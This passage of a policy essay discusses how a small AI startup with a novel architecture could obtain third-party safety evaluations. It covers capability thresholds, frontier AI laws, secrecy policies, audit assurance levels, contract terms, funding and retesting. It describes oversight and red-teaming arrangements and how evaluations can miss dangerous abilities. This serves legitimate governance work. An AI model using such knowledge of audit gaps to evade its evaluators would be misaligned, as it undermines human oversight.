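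Magic does not appear to have published the result of any dangerous-capability test, and LTM-2-mini seems to be the last model it has described in detail. By 2026 a score of 50% was no longer unusual. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* reports 67.87% for a 14-billion-parameter model after four days of training on 48 chips. Qwen3-14B, the open-weight model Nous started from, already scored 60.79%. Both scores are on problems from August 2024 to May 2025, so they are not strictly comparable with a score from the time of Magic's policy. Even so, a company with a competitive coding model in 2026 has very probably passed 50%. Magic may have run its tests privately, halted development, dropped the policy, or never trained such a model. An outsider cannot tell which, and this seems a worse flaw in the policy than the choice of benchmark.

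The benchmark is also out of date. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) lists a top score of 90.52%, for Claude Fable 5.1, and the firm no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. In 2024, 50% was close to the best that public models could do. Now a 50% threshold covers models that anyone can download, and a developer that has to halt work over such a model will be tempted to ignore its own rule. Magic's private trigger should stay useful for longer because it moves with the public models. But if public models become dangerous, a relative trigger will not flag a new model that is only as good as they are.

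### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's template has two stages. The "pre-frontier" measures apply immediately and consist mostly of inexpensive benchmarks. Under them, a developer may regard its model as safe to develop and release, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, while all of these conditions hold:

- The model scores below the General Capability Threshold on every listed test of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The developer sets these limits a little below the best models of early 2024, for example.
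- It scores below the Pre-Hazard Thresholds on every listed test of skills related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. These limits are well below the scores of human experts and of the leading models at that time.
- It has no special training on chemical or biological data, such as gene sequences.

If any one of these fails, the "frontier" measures take effect at once. METR leaves the threshold scores blank for the developer to fill in, but lists other models' results as a guide.

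From the start, the developer consults a third-party auditor every three to six months about its scores and its forecasts of how much more training compute would take it over a threshold. It also publishes the scores whenever it releases a model. The research group could do the auditor's job at this stage in a day or two, since it would only have to read a short report and perhaps repeat a benchmark. Under Magic's policy, by contrast, an outsider might hear nothing until after the developer had crossed the threshold.

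The frontier measures are much more demanding. The developer must identify tasks that a dangerous ability would require and show that its model cannot do them, even after the effort an attacker with the weights and code might make, including further training on harmful tasks. A committee and a third party then review the report and decide which abilities they can rule out. The developer repeats the process every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last model evaluated this way.

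Before training a larger version of its leading model, the developer must also write a safety case and have a third party approve it. A safety case is a structured argument that the larger model will not cross a danger threshold before the right safeguards are in place. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it stops frontier development until it can. An outside organisation audits compliance with the whole policy once a year.

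A three-person company could not meet some of these requirements. For a model that can automate AI research, METR's example requires security against the top-priority operations of national cyber agencies. No startup could provide this alone, so in practice the company would have to stop or hand the model to someone with better defences.

### The template applied to a small coding model

Suppose the company has trained a 3-billion-parameter model, mostly on code and ordinary text. The reference scores below come from the template, while the thresholds and the model's scores are invented.

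| Benchmark | What it tests | Reference score | Company's threshold | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 85.7% (GPT-4o) | 75% | 51% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 76.6% (GPT-4o) | 60% | 47% |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 91.0% (GPT-4o) | 80% | 72% |
| ProtocolQA | Laboratory procedures | 57.4% (GPT-4o); 79% (human expert) | 45% | 30% |
| eyeballvul | Finding security flaws in real software | 14.1% (Claude 3 Opus) | 8% | 5% |
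| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 48.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 35% | 38% |

The model is under the limit on five tests and over it on one, so the company has to tell its auditor and begin the frontier measures. It can't offset the high contest score with the low knowledge score. If the model had scored 33% on LiveCodeBench, the company could have released it after publishing the six results.

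Three percentage points is a small margin for so large a difference in cost. If the company used 200 contest problems, chance alone could move the score by nearly seven points either way, and a second run on different problems might well come out below 35%. The founders would have an incentive to rerun the test, so they should agree with the auditor beforehand on the problems, the prompt and the number of attempts, and count the first result.

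Evaluators may not find a danger. In this case they would probably start with the skills closest to the failed test, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. METR offers a shortcut, in which a developer argues that its model lacks a dangerous ability because its general abilities are no better than those of another model already tested. This would save a small developer a lot of work if its model were an ordinary transformer. The argument is weaker for a new architecture, because two models with the same average score may differ widely in particular skills.

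### How a familiar benchmark can miss a new design

METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities", so it has developers set their thresholds low. That works if dangerous abilities rise roughly in step with test scores. Experience with transformers gives some reason to expect that they do, but nobody can know in advance whether they will in an unfamiliar design.

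The 50% line might fail for Magic's own model. Contest problems fit on a page, and a model that can hold 10 million lines of code might be mediocre at them but unusually good at finding a security flaw that depends on two distant parts of a large program. The 50% line would not detect that ability. METR's list is better here because eyeballvul uses real software, though even that test can only detect an ability that someone thought to look for.

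A company could also stay under every threshold by accident if the usual prompts suited its model as badly as they suited RWKV. The template's detailed instructions for getting the best out of a model apply to agent tests, where the model uses tools over many steps. For a new architecture, they should apply to the simple tests as well.

Rapid improvement is harder to guard against. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's score on one test follows

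score = 100 / (1 + 64 / C)

where C is training compute and the smallest run uses one unit. Runs of 1, 4, 16 and 64 units then score about 2%, 6%, 20% and 50%. A company that has trained only the first two, and extends a straight line through them with each quadrupling of compute as one step, would expect to reach 40% at about 210,000 units. The model actually gets there at 43. Adding the third run and drawing the line through the last two brings the forecast down to about 114 units, which is still more than twice the true figure.

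In this example, the company also goes from 20% to 50% in one quadrupling of compute. If it tests only finished models, as in Magic's policy, it crosses a 40% threshold partway through a training run and doesn't find out until the end. Under METR's template, the developer also tests during development, which should catch the crossing sooner. Testing a saved copy of a small model every day or two would cost very little.

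The rule against special training on biological data applies whatever the model scores. A company with a new architecture could add a similar condition, that one outside expert read the design and propose suitable tests before the first release. This would take a few days of the expert's time, which is more reasonable than applying the frontier measures to every new design from the start, since most will be harmless and many won't work. The company could also call the auditor whenever its model clearly beats transformers trained with similar compute on any test, even if its absolute score is low. The founders will notice such a result anyway, because it is good news for the business.

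### What the law requires

None of the main laws would require the three-person company to accept an outside evaluation. Training the example model on a trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 560 times as many. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line. The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to testing the models themselves. They can go without external evaluators if the model is similarly safe or safer than one already assessed, which would be hard to show for an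 unfamiliar architecture, or if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Small firms can ask the EU's AI Office for support, but their size alone does not exempt them. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based on the Code, has a section on independent external assessors that such a firm could adapt.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, with a common template and closely matching definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This requirement begins in 2028, and the other two states' laws have no equivalent (Latham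 & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

| Law | Main threshold | Outside evaluation | Effect on the three-person company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes, for signatories, with exceptions | No duty to be evaluated |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations; audits only above $500 million in revenue | Yearly audit from 2028 | None |
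| New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 | Closely similar to Illinois | No audit duty | None |

The engrossed bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text than the one the governor signed, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under this version, a developer of such a model with revenue of $500 million or less has lighter duties than a large developer. It must publish a short description of each new model, report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need an auditor, and the bill's main civil penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers.

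Even a large developer's audit covers only whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own published safety framework, and the state of its internal controls. The auditor does not have to test the model. A company that wrote a weak framework and followed it could presumably pass. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

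Two definitions in the bill could matter to a small developer. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the company could share even a frontier model with the research group before publishing anything. The count of operations, however, includes both the original training run and any later training a developer applies to an existing model. A startup that converts a very large open-weight model to its own design, as Subquadratic did with a model whose training compute is unknown, might therefore become a frontier developer without having paid for most of the compute. The text is ambiguous, because it also describes a frontier developer as someone who trains the model using that much computing power. Such a company should ask a lawyer before assuming it is too small to qualify.

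New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California has also considered a bill, AB 1405, that would create a state register of AI auditors. The register might help the founders find an evaluator, but the bill would regulate auditors and would not require a developer to commission an audit.

### Whether to exempt small developers

Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reports supporters' argument that the law concentrates on the most capable models and spares basic chatbots and office tools the paperwork. Cost is another reason to exempt small developers. Much of the work in an audit is the same for a small company as for a large one, so a yearly audit might take a tenth of a startup's budget and a negligible share of OpenAI's. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and evaluating harmless small models would leave them less time for dangerous large ones. The compute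 threshold is also a fair guide to who can build the most powerful systems by ordinary methods. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would need about eight years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The case against exempting small developers is strongest for those that don't use ordinary methods. If a new architecture needs only a twentieth of a transformer's compute to reach the same ability, it could match a transformer trained with 10²⁶ operations using 5 × 10²⁴, which is below both the Illinois and the EU thresholds. Its developer might have three employees, no revenue and few outsiders watching it. The California report on frontier AI describes general thresholds based on developer size as undesirable. Among measures of cost, it favors compute, combined with other metrics. It also describes thresholds based on the results of risk evaluations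 as promising, but notes practical problems with them.

A threshold based on test results, as in METR's template, would fit this case better than one based on revenue. But a regulator would have to keep the benchmarks up to date, make every small developer run the tests, and find a way to catch companies that report false scores. For now, exempting small companies from yearly audits seems right, because the cost is certain and most of their models can do little harm. Exempting them from reporting a serious incident is harder to justify, because a report would take three founders an hour or two. The Illinois bill only encourages such reports for models below its compute threshold.

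## The agreement between developer and evaluator, from first contact to publication

No law requires the three-person company to accept an outside evaluation, so the company and the research group have to agree on what the group may see, what it may publish and who pays. Most published terms come from large developers or the organisations that test them. A small firm can copy some of these terms unchanged, but others would work badly for it.

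### First contact

The founders want to find out whether anyone will test their model, but they don't want to reveal the design by asking. The evaluation group's problem is that claims to have beaten the transformer are common and mostly wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 such claims arrive in a year and two are right. A quick test that passes 90% of the right claims and 5% of the wrong ones lets through about 12, of which about two are right. The first test should therefore take very little effort, and passing it shouldn't guarantee a full evaluation. The group could send 50 new questions through the company's interface and compare the answers with those of a transformer of similar size, which might take an afternoon.

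Evaluators are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues also report that evaluators choose their work partly by the expected risk and partly by what they would learn, for example from trying a new kind of access. This helps a small developer, which can offer to let evaluators inspect everything, as large companies have seldom done.

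A first message can say a good deal without describing the design:

- the claim in one sentence, and which transformer the company compares its model with
- the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the hardware
- test scores, with the number of attempts behind each
- what the model can do besides write, such as run code or go online
- what access the company would give, and where
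- whether the founders think the design would be dangerous if it spread

The developer's first message to the evaluator should leave out code, diagrams and the name of any known technique the design builds on. If the founders think their efficiency gain is the dangerous part, they should also leave out the figures that reveal it and offer to discuss them on a call.

Founders who fear theft can also protect themselves with the kind of fingerprint hashmarks use for answers. They write a full description of the design, add a long random string so that nobody can guess the contents, and send only the fingerprint. If there is a dispute, they reveal the file and anyone can check that it produces the same fingerprint. This proves that the company had the description when it sent the fingerprint, but not that the idea was original or that it works.

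The group should be reluctant to sign a confidentiality agreement at this stage. It may be working on similar ideas, and if it reads the developer's design and later publishes something similar, it will struggle to show that it developed the work independently.

### When the design may be dangerous to spread

Conjecture, an AI alignment research company, has published its internal policy on information hazards, which sorts projects into secret, private and public. People who know about a secret project may discuss it only with one another, and a document lists their names and any facts they may share more widely. Named groups may share a private project, and anyone may hear about a public one. The three founders' first message could consist of such shareable facts.

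A coordinator and the project's leader decide together whether a project is secret, private or public. Anyone may ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Relaxing the secrecy is harder, because every member of a secret project must agree before it becomes private, and making a private project public also requires the agreement of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. When two organisations work together, both their coordinators have access to the project, and they should agree on someone to settle disputes about disclosure.

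Conjecture favors short lists because a secret is less likely to be kept as more people learn it. If each person keeps a secret with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n people all keep it is pⁿ. Conjecture calculates this for 30 people, and the other columns use the same formula for the three-person company.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | 3 founders | Founders and 2 evaluators | Founders and 10 evaluators | 30 people |
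|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 88% | 74% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 51% | 21% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 25% | 4% |

Real people differ in reliability, and a secret can leak from one badly protected folder even if nobody reveals it. But the table still supports letting two evaluators read the design instead of ten.

Conjecture prefers to share secrets by word of mouth, but this part of its policy needs changing for an evaluation because an evaluator has to keep records that someone else can check. The policy covers only information that would speed up the development of more capable AI, and explicitly excludes anything that is merely bad for the company's reputation. A contract should keep that limit, or the founders could call an embarrassing test result an information hazard.

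Some alignment researchers want much more secrecy. They argue that almost any insight into how AI works helps people building more powerful systems, that these people far outnumber those working on safety, and that nobody can take back a published idea. On this view, researchers should discuss such ideas only with a trusted few, if at all.

The main objection is that secrecy prevents checking. Ideas that greatly improve AI are rare, and someone who never shows an idea to others may go on believing in it even if it doesn't work. Experienced researchers also tend to ignore a stranger's idea unless it comes with strong evidence, because there are too many ideas to try. If that is right, a rival would benefit most from learning which ideas work, and could learn this from the research group's report. Conjecture's examples of hazards include revealing that it uses a particular published technique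 to train networks faster.

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues for openness about test results. The essay, written at the request of ARC Evals, the team that became METR, argues that people take too few precautions when they underestimate what AI can do. It gives a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress. Part of the reasoning is that faster progress now uses up easy improvements, so progress is slower later. If speeding up progress by one day now slows it by half a day later, and a later day is worth twice as much for safety work, the two effects cancel out.

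These are one person's estimates about the abilities of existing systems, especially agents built from language models. The author favours such agents partly because people can follow the steps they take. That reason doesn't apply to an opaque new architecture, so the argument supports publishing what the company's model can do much more than publishing how the model works.

The founders can keep the design secret until a small scaling analysis shows whether it beats a transformer. If it doesn't, there is probably little hazard left to manage, and they can publish. The group should therefore run this analysis early, before either side spends much on secrecy.

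### How much assurance to buy

An evaluation should inform a particular decision, such as whether to release the model or to train a larger one. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, its French counterpart, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to first determine what is relevant to a decision.

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes three functions that outside assessors can serve. In confirmation, they check the developer's own tests by repeating them or by reviewing the methods and reasoning. In robustness work, they apply their own methods, including attacks. In supplementation, they provide skills or staff that the developer lacks. A company of three may have no safety tests to confirm, so much of the group's work would be supplementation. The Forum says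 such work is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing tests for the developer's use, so a report on it should not be presented as an independent audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. Charnock and colleagues' three Access Levels are a separate scale and cover only what the evaluator can see and do. The costs are Brundage and colleagues' loose estimates from January 2026.

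| Level | Typical length | Access | What the audit can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; staff interviews | Problems in systems nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
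| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The authors recommend AAL-1, the lowest level, as the minimum for the most capable models. At the time of writing, they thought AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. An AAL-1 audit normally provides little information about a company as a whole, but they make an exception for a company that does almost nothing besides develop the audited system. In this respect, AAL-1 suits a small company better than a large one.

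In other respects the levels fit the three-person company badly. AAL-1 can miss abilities that need skilled elicitation, and these are especially hard to find in a new architecture. Reading the design requires white-box access, which the scheme reserves for engagements that last years. An evaluator embedded in the company for that long would be a quarter of its team and might soon think like a colleague. The company probably needs an unusual combination of white-box access and only a few weeks of work, and the report should describe that combination instead of claiming a level.

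### Four sets of terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's terms for external testing and includes excerpts from its contracts. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for third-party evaluations covers methods, such as how to make tests realistic and results reproducible.

METR, AVERI and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its standard, AEF-1, lists minimum conditions for a credible evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, the evaluator must at least be able to make open-ended queries and should ideally have access to the model's internals. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

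| Terms | Payment | Publication | Use for the three-person company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Offered to every tester; never depends on results | OpenAI reviews and approves | Copy the payment rule; limit the approval |
| Frontier Model Forum | Still needs a lasting funding model | Still needs rules for sharing findings | Use its three functions to describe the work |
| AEF-1 | Never depends on results; the evaluator discloses financial dependence | The evaluator controls how it presents results and discloses limits on publication | Adopt nearly whole |
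| Brundage and colleagues | Should move away from payment by the audited company | Full report to the board, summary to the public | Copy the report's structure; ignore the scale |

OpenAI's contract could conflict with AEF-1. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. But the published excerpt of the contract requires written approval before any publication and doesn't limit the grounds for refusal.

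### Confidentiality and ownership of findings

OpenAI's excerpts are useful as a draft for such clauses. Under them, the tester keeps the right, or gets a licence, to use its own findings for non-commercial research. Confidential information includes any model OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, that model's outputs, and anything the tester discovered by using it.

For OpenAI, part of this restriction usually only delays publication, because it ends when the company releases the model. The three-person company may never release its model, in which case the same wording would let it block every finding permanently. A better clause would protect the design but, after a fixed review period, let the group report how the model behaves.

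In another excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they are secret. This suits a small firm well because its architecture would stay protected as a trade secret, while ordinary facts about staff and finances would stop being confidential.

The same excerpt exempts anything the tester develops independently through people who have had no access to the confidential material. The group can use this exemption by keeping a list of the members who have read the design. The other members can then continue their own architecture research without suspicion, while those on the list may have to avoid similar projects for a while.

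A small company is more likely than a large one to close or be sold before the evaluation ends. The contract should bind any buyer to the publication terms and specify what happens to the evaluator's copy of the weights if the company closes without a buyer.

### Security duties and legal protection for testers

The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any, and wants developers to give them only the minimum they need. Both rules seem sensible, but the founders can't judge what the minimum is for a design that nobody has tested, so the evaluators should be able to ask for more by giving a written reason. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an independent mediator quickly settle disagreements over access. They also say that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse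 inference, as financial auditors do. A small firm will often have a real reason to refuse, and the report should then describe what the evaluators could not examine and what that leaves uncertain.

The developer also has duties to the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues say companies should promise not to look at the test questions, keep them or train on them without the evaluator's consent. The evaluator can also plant marked phrases among its questions and check later models for signs of having learned them. Technical protections such as secure enclaves help, but most small engagements will probably rely on the developer's promise.

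Testers also need protection from the developer. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's HAI institute, reviewed the policies of seven large AI developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. The developers' terms of service often prohibited the attacks that a safety test requires, so researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. The brief proposes a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. Many companies already make this promise to security researchers who test ordinary software, and the US Department of Justice gives those researchers some protection. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour in AI.

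An invited group can put its safe harbour in the contract. The developer would authorise the kinds of attack listed there and agree not to sue the group or its individual members over them. As the containment failures of 2026 showed, this promise can't cover harm to anyone else, because the developer can't waive another company's rights. The authorisation should therefore name the machines the group may attack as well as the methods it may use.

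### Who does what

The table combines the arrangements from the earlier cases into one plan for the three-person company.

| Work | The company | The research group | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Describes every operation; finds the proof or hires someone to | Agrees the specification, lists the assumptions and reruns the checker | People the system may affect help to write the specification |
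| Scaling analysis | Trains the series of models; hands over the models and training records | Chooses the comparison models, measures the errors and records a forecast before the larger run | A sponsor may lend computing power |
| Ablation | Explains the parts; supplies the training code and data | Chooses what to replace, and retrains | – |
| Red-teaming | Explains how to prompt the model; supplies versions with and without safeguards | Writes the threat model, contains the test, attacks and scores | Specialists judge answers on biology or hacking |
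| Repairs | Designs and makes them | Tests them again | An outside adviser helps if the founders are stuck |
| Report | Corrects facts and marks secrets | Writes it and decides the conclusions | A neutral reader settles disputes |

Each side needs the other's help in every row except repairs. There, the group should describe the failure and leave the repair to someone else, which is hard when the group knows how to fix it and the founders don't. If the group does suggest a repair, the report should say so, and a member who had no part in the suggestion should test the repair.

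Settling the questions and standards of success before the first run matters more for a new design than for a well-known kind of model, because there are no established habits or earlier reports to limit an evaluator's freedom to choose a flattering measure afterwards.

According to OpenAI, outside reviewers commented on its method for estimating the worst misuse of its open-weight gpt-oss models before their release. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. A startup can do the same on a single page at no cost, and later readers can judge whether the reasons were good.

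### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or in credit for using its models, and says some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues agree with that rule but think it isn't enough, because an evaluator may still hope for another contract.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) illustrates the danger of financial conflicts of interest with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. The paper proposes a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each large company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at about $10 million to $50 million. Evaluators would also have to rotate between companies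 after a set period.

The formula would raise almost nothing from a small developer. A company that spent $1 million on equipment would owe $500. But the fund could easily afford to help one, since a $300,000 AAL-1 audit would take 3% of the smallest of those contributions. The proposal is about large companies, so opening the fund to small ones would take a separate decision. That would be a good use of the money if the designs nobody else is watching are the most likely to surprise people.

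Until such a fund exists, many startups will be unable to afford the full price. Guide Labs, with $9.3 million in seed funding, would spend 3% to 6% of it on one AAL-1 audit. A company with $1 million would spend 30% to 60%. But auditing a small model takes less computing power and fewer interviews than auditing a large developer's system, so the actual price might be much lower.

The evaluator's independence also depends on its finances. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A group charging a developer $300,000 would need $3 million in yearly income to stay at 10%, and few small groups have that much. Requiring evaluators to disclose the share is more realistic for now.

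The form of payment affects how much control the evaluator has. In their study of African projects, Adan and colleagues counted a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controlled, but a provider's computing credits as only partly under its control, because the provider could withdraw them. The founders could therefore pay the whole fee into a neutral account before testing starts, with instructions to release it on a fixed date whatever the evaluator finds.

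Someone other than the developer may also have a reason to pay. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, regulators and business customers, without recommending any of them. For the three-person company, the most likely payer is a prospective investor or a first large customer, who would lose money if the claims were false. An investor who already owns shares would be a worse choice, since bad news would reduce the shares' value.

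### When only one group is willing

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts about estimating the risks of advanced AI. One of the workshop's conclusions was that an organisation should not provide services to a model's developer and later audit that developer. The paper states this as a principle and does not test whether following it improves audits, but the Enron case makes the principle plausible. People who helped to build something have a stake in its success and may share its builders' blind spots.

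A small developer may object that only one group has answered its messages. If that group helps with the scaling analysis and the rule then bars it from red-teaming, nobody will do the red-teaming. An evaluation with a disclosed conflict of interest is better than none, at least if readers give it less weight because of the conflict.

This reply seems right about the first evaluation of a model that looks harmless, but weaker as the stakes rise. If the first tests suggest a dangerous ability, other evaluators will have more reason to take an interest, and the founders will have results to show them. The contract could therefore let the one willing group do everything at first, but require a second opinion before the company releases a model that has crossed an agreed threshold.

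If one group both advises the developer and evaluates the system, it can give the two jobs to different people. Those who advised the founders would not score the attacks, and someone from another institution would read the draft with access to the raw results. That reader might need only two or three days, so finding one would be much easier than finding a second full team. The report should list any advice the group gave and the parts of the system it influenced.

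### What the report may say

Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to state its scope and exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. The board and executives would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. In a company of three, the founders are the board, so no one above them will read the full report and question them if they ignore it. Sending the full report to a lead investor as well would help.

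The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes maximum transparency the default. Readers should be able to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. The UK AI Security Institute's summary adds an exception it calls selective disclosure, in which evaluators withhold material such as test questions on biological weapons or hacking, and detailed methods for bypassing a model's safeguards.

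An unpublished architecture needs one more exception, which is hard to define because a report with no diagrams can still reveal the design through a remark such as "the attack exploits the model's fixed-size memory". Jackson and colleagues describe support for giving different readers different amounts of detail. The evaluator could publish that an attack specific to the design succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, and give the method only to the founders and a trusted safety institute.

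Readers then have to trust that the redactions are justified. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR has read an unredacted safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. The neutral reader of the group's draft could do the same in a sentence or two.

Publishing a good result can also do harm if the design is an information hazard. If the group reported that an unnamed three-person company had matched a transformer with a twentieth of the compute, every laboratory would learn that such a design exists. The group could leave out the efficiency figure and report only what the model can and can't do. It should tell the founders before signing that it may do this, because the figure is what they will most want to advertise.

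### Disputes and unwelcome findings

Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors and respond to draft conclusions at set points. The company's objections and the auditor's replies should go into the record and, where appropriate, into the report. If the two still disagree, an arbitrator would decide. Formal arbitration could cost a startup more than the evaluation, so the contract might instead name one academic, bound by the same duty of confidentiality, to rule on disputed passages within two weeks.

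Without such limits, a right of approval can distort the public record even if nobody lies. Suppose ten small companies each commission an evaluation, the evaluators find a serious fault in five of the systems, and the companies block four of those five reports. The public sees six reports, only one of which describes a serious fault, and concludes that about a sixth of such systems have serious faults when half of them do.

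To discourage the developer from suppressing the report, the two sides would announce the engagement before the results exist, publishing the evaluator's name, the model's version, the scope and the expected date. The developer would then have 30 days to review the draft for secrets and errors, and its silence would count as consent. If it still blocked the report, the evaluator could at least say that it had finished the work and that the developer had declined to publish. The founders would know in advance that readers would draw their own conclusions from that statement.

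If the group learns that a model already in use is helping someone cause serious harm, the contract should let it tell the people at risk and the relevant authority at once, without waiting 30 days. OpenAI's excerpts permit disclosures that the law requires, provided the tester makes a reasonable effort to limit them, but few laws would require any disclosure about a model this small. Jackson and colleagues record support for legally protecting people who reveal a risk before a fix exists. Such a law would make this clause easier to use, but the company can already provide its part of the protection through the contract.

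### What triggers a retest

Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. Each certificate would name the model version, the safeguards and how people access the model, and would define a material change. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. For the three-person company, the parts of the evaluation to repeat depend on which evidence the change undermines.

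| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Further training on the same design | Red-teaming, and any proof about the weights |
| A larger model | Tests for dangerous abilities, and a comparison with the forecast |
| A change to the architecture | The reading of the design, the scaling analysis and the search for new attacks |
| New code around the model | Proofs about that code |
| New tools or internet access | Red-teaming with those tools |
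| A serious incident, or a new attack on a similar design | The tests closest to it |

The company has to report these changes because nobody else will notice most of them, although the group can occasionally check the fingerprint of the weights in service. A startup may retrain its model every week, and a full retest each time would be impractical. The group could run a short automated set of tests on every new version, and return in person when a score moves sharply or when the company makes any of the other changes in the table.
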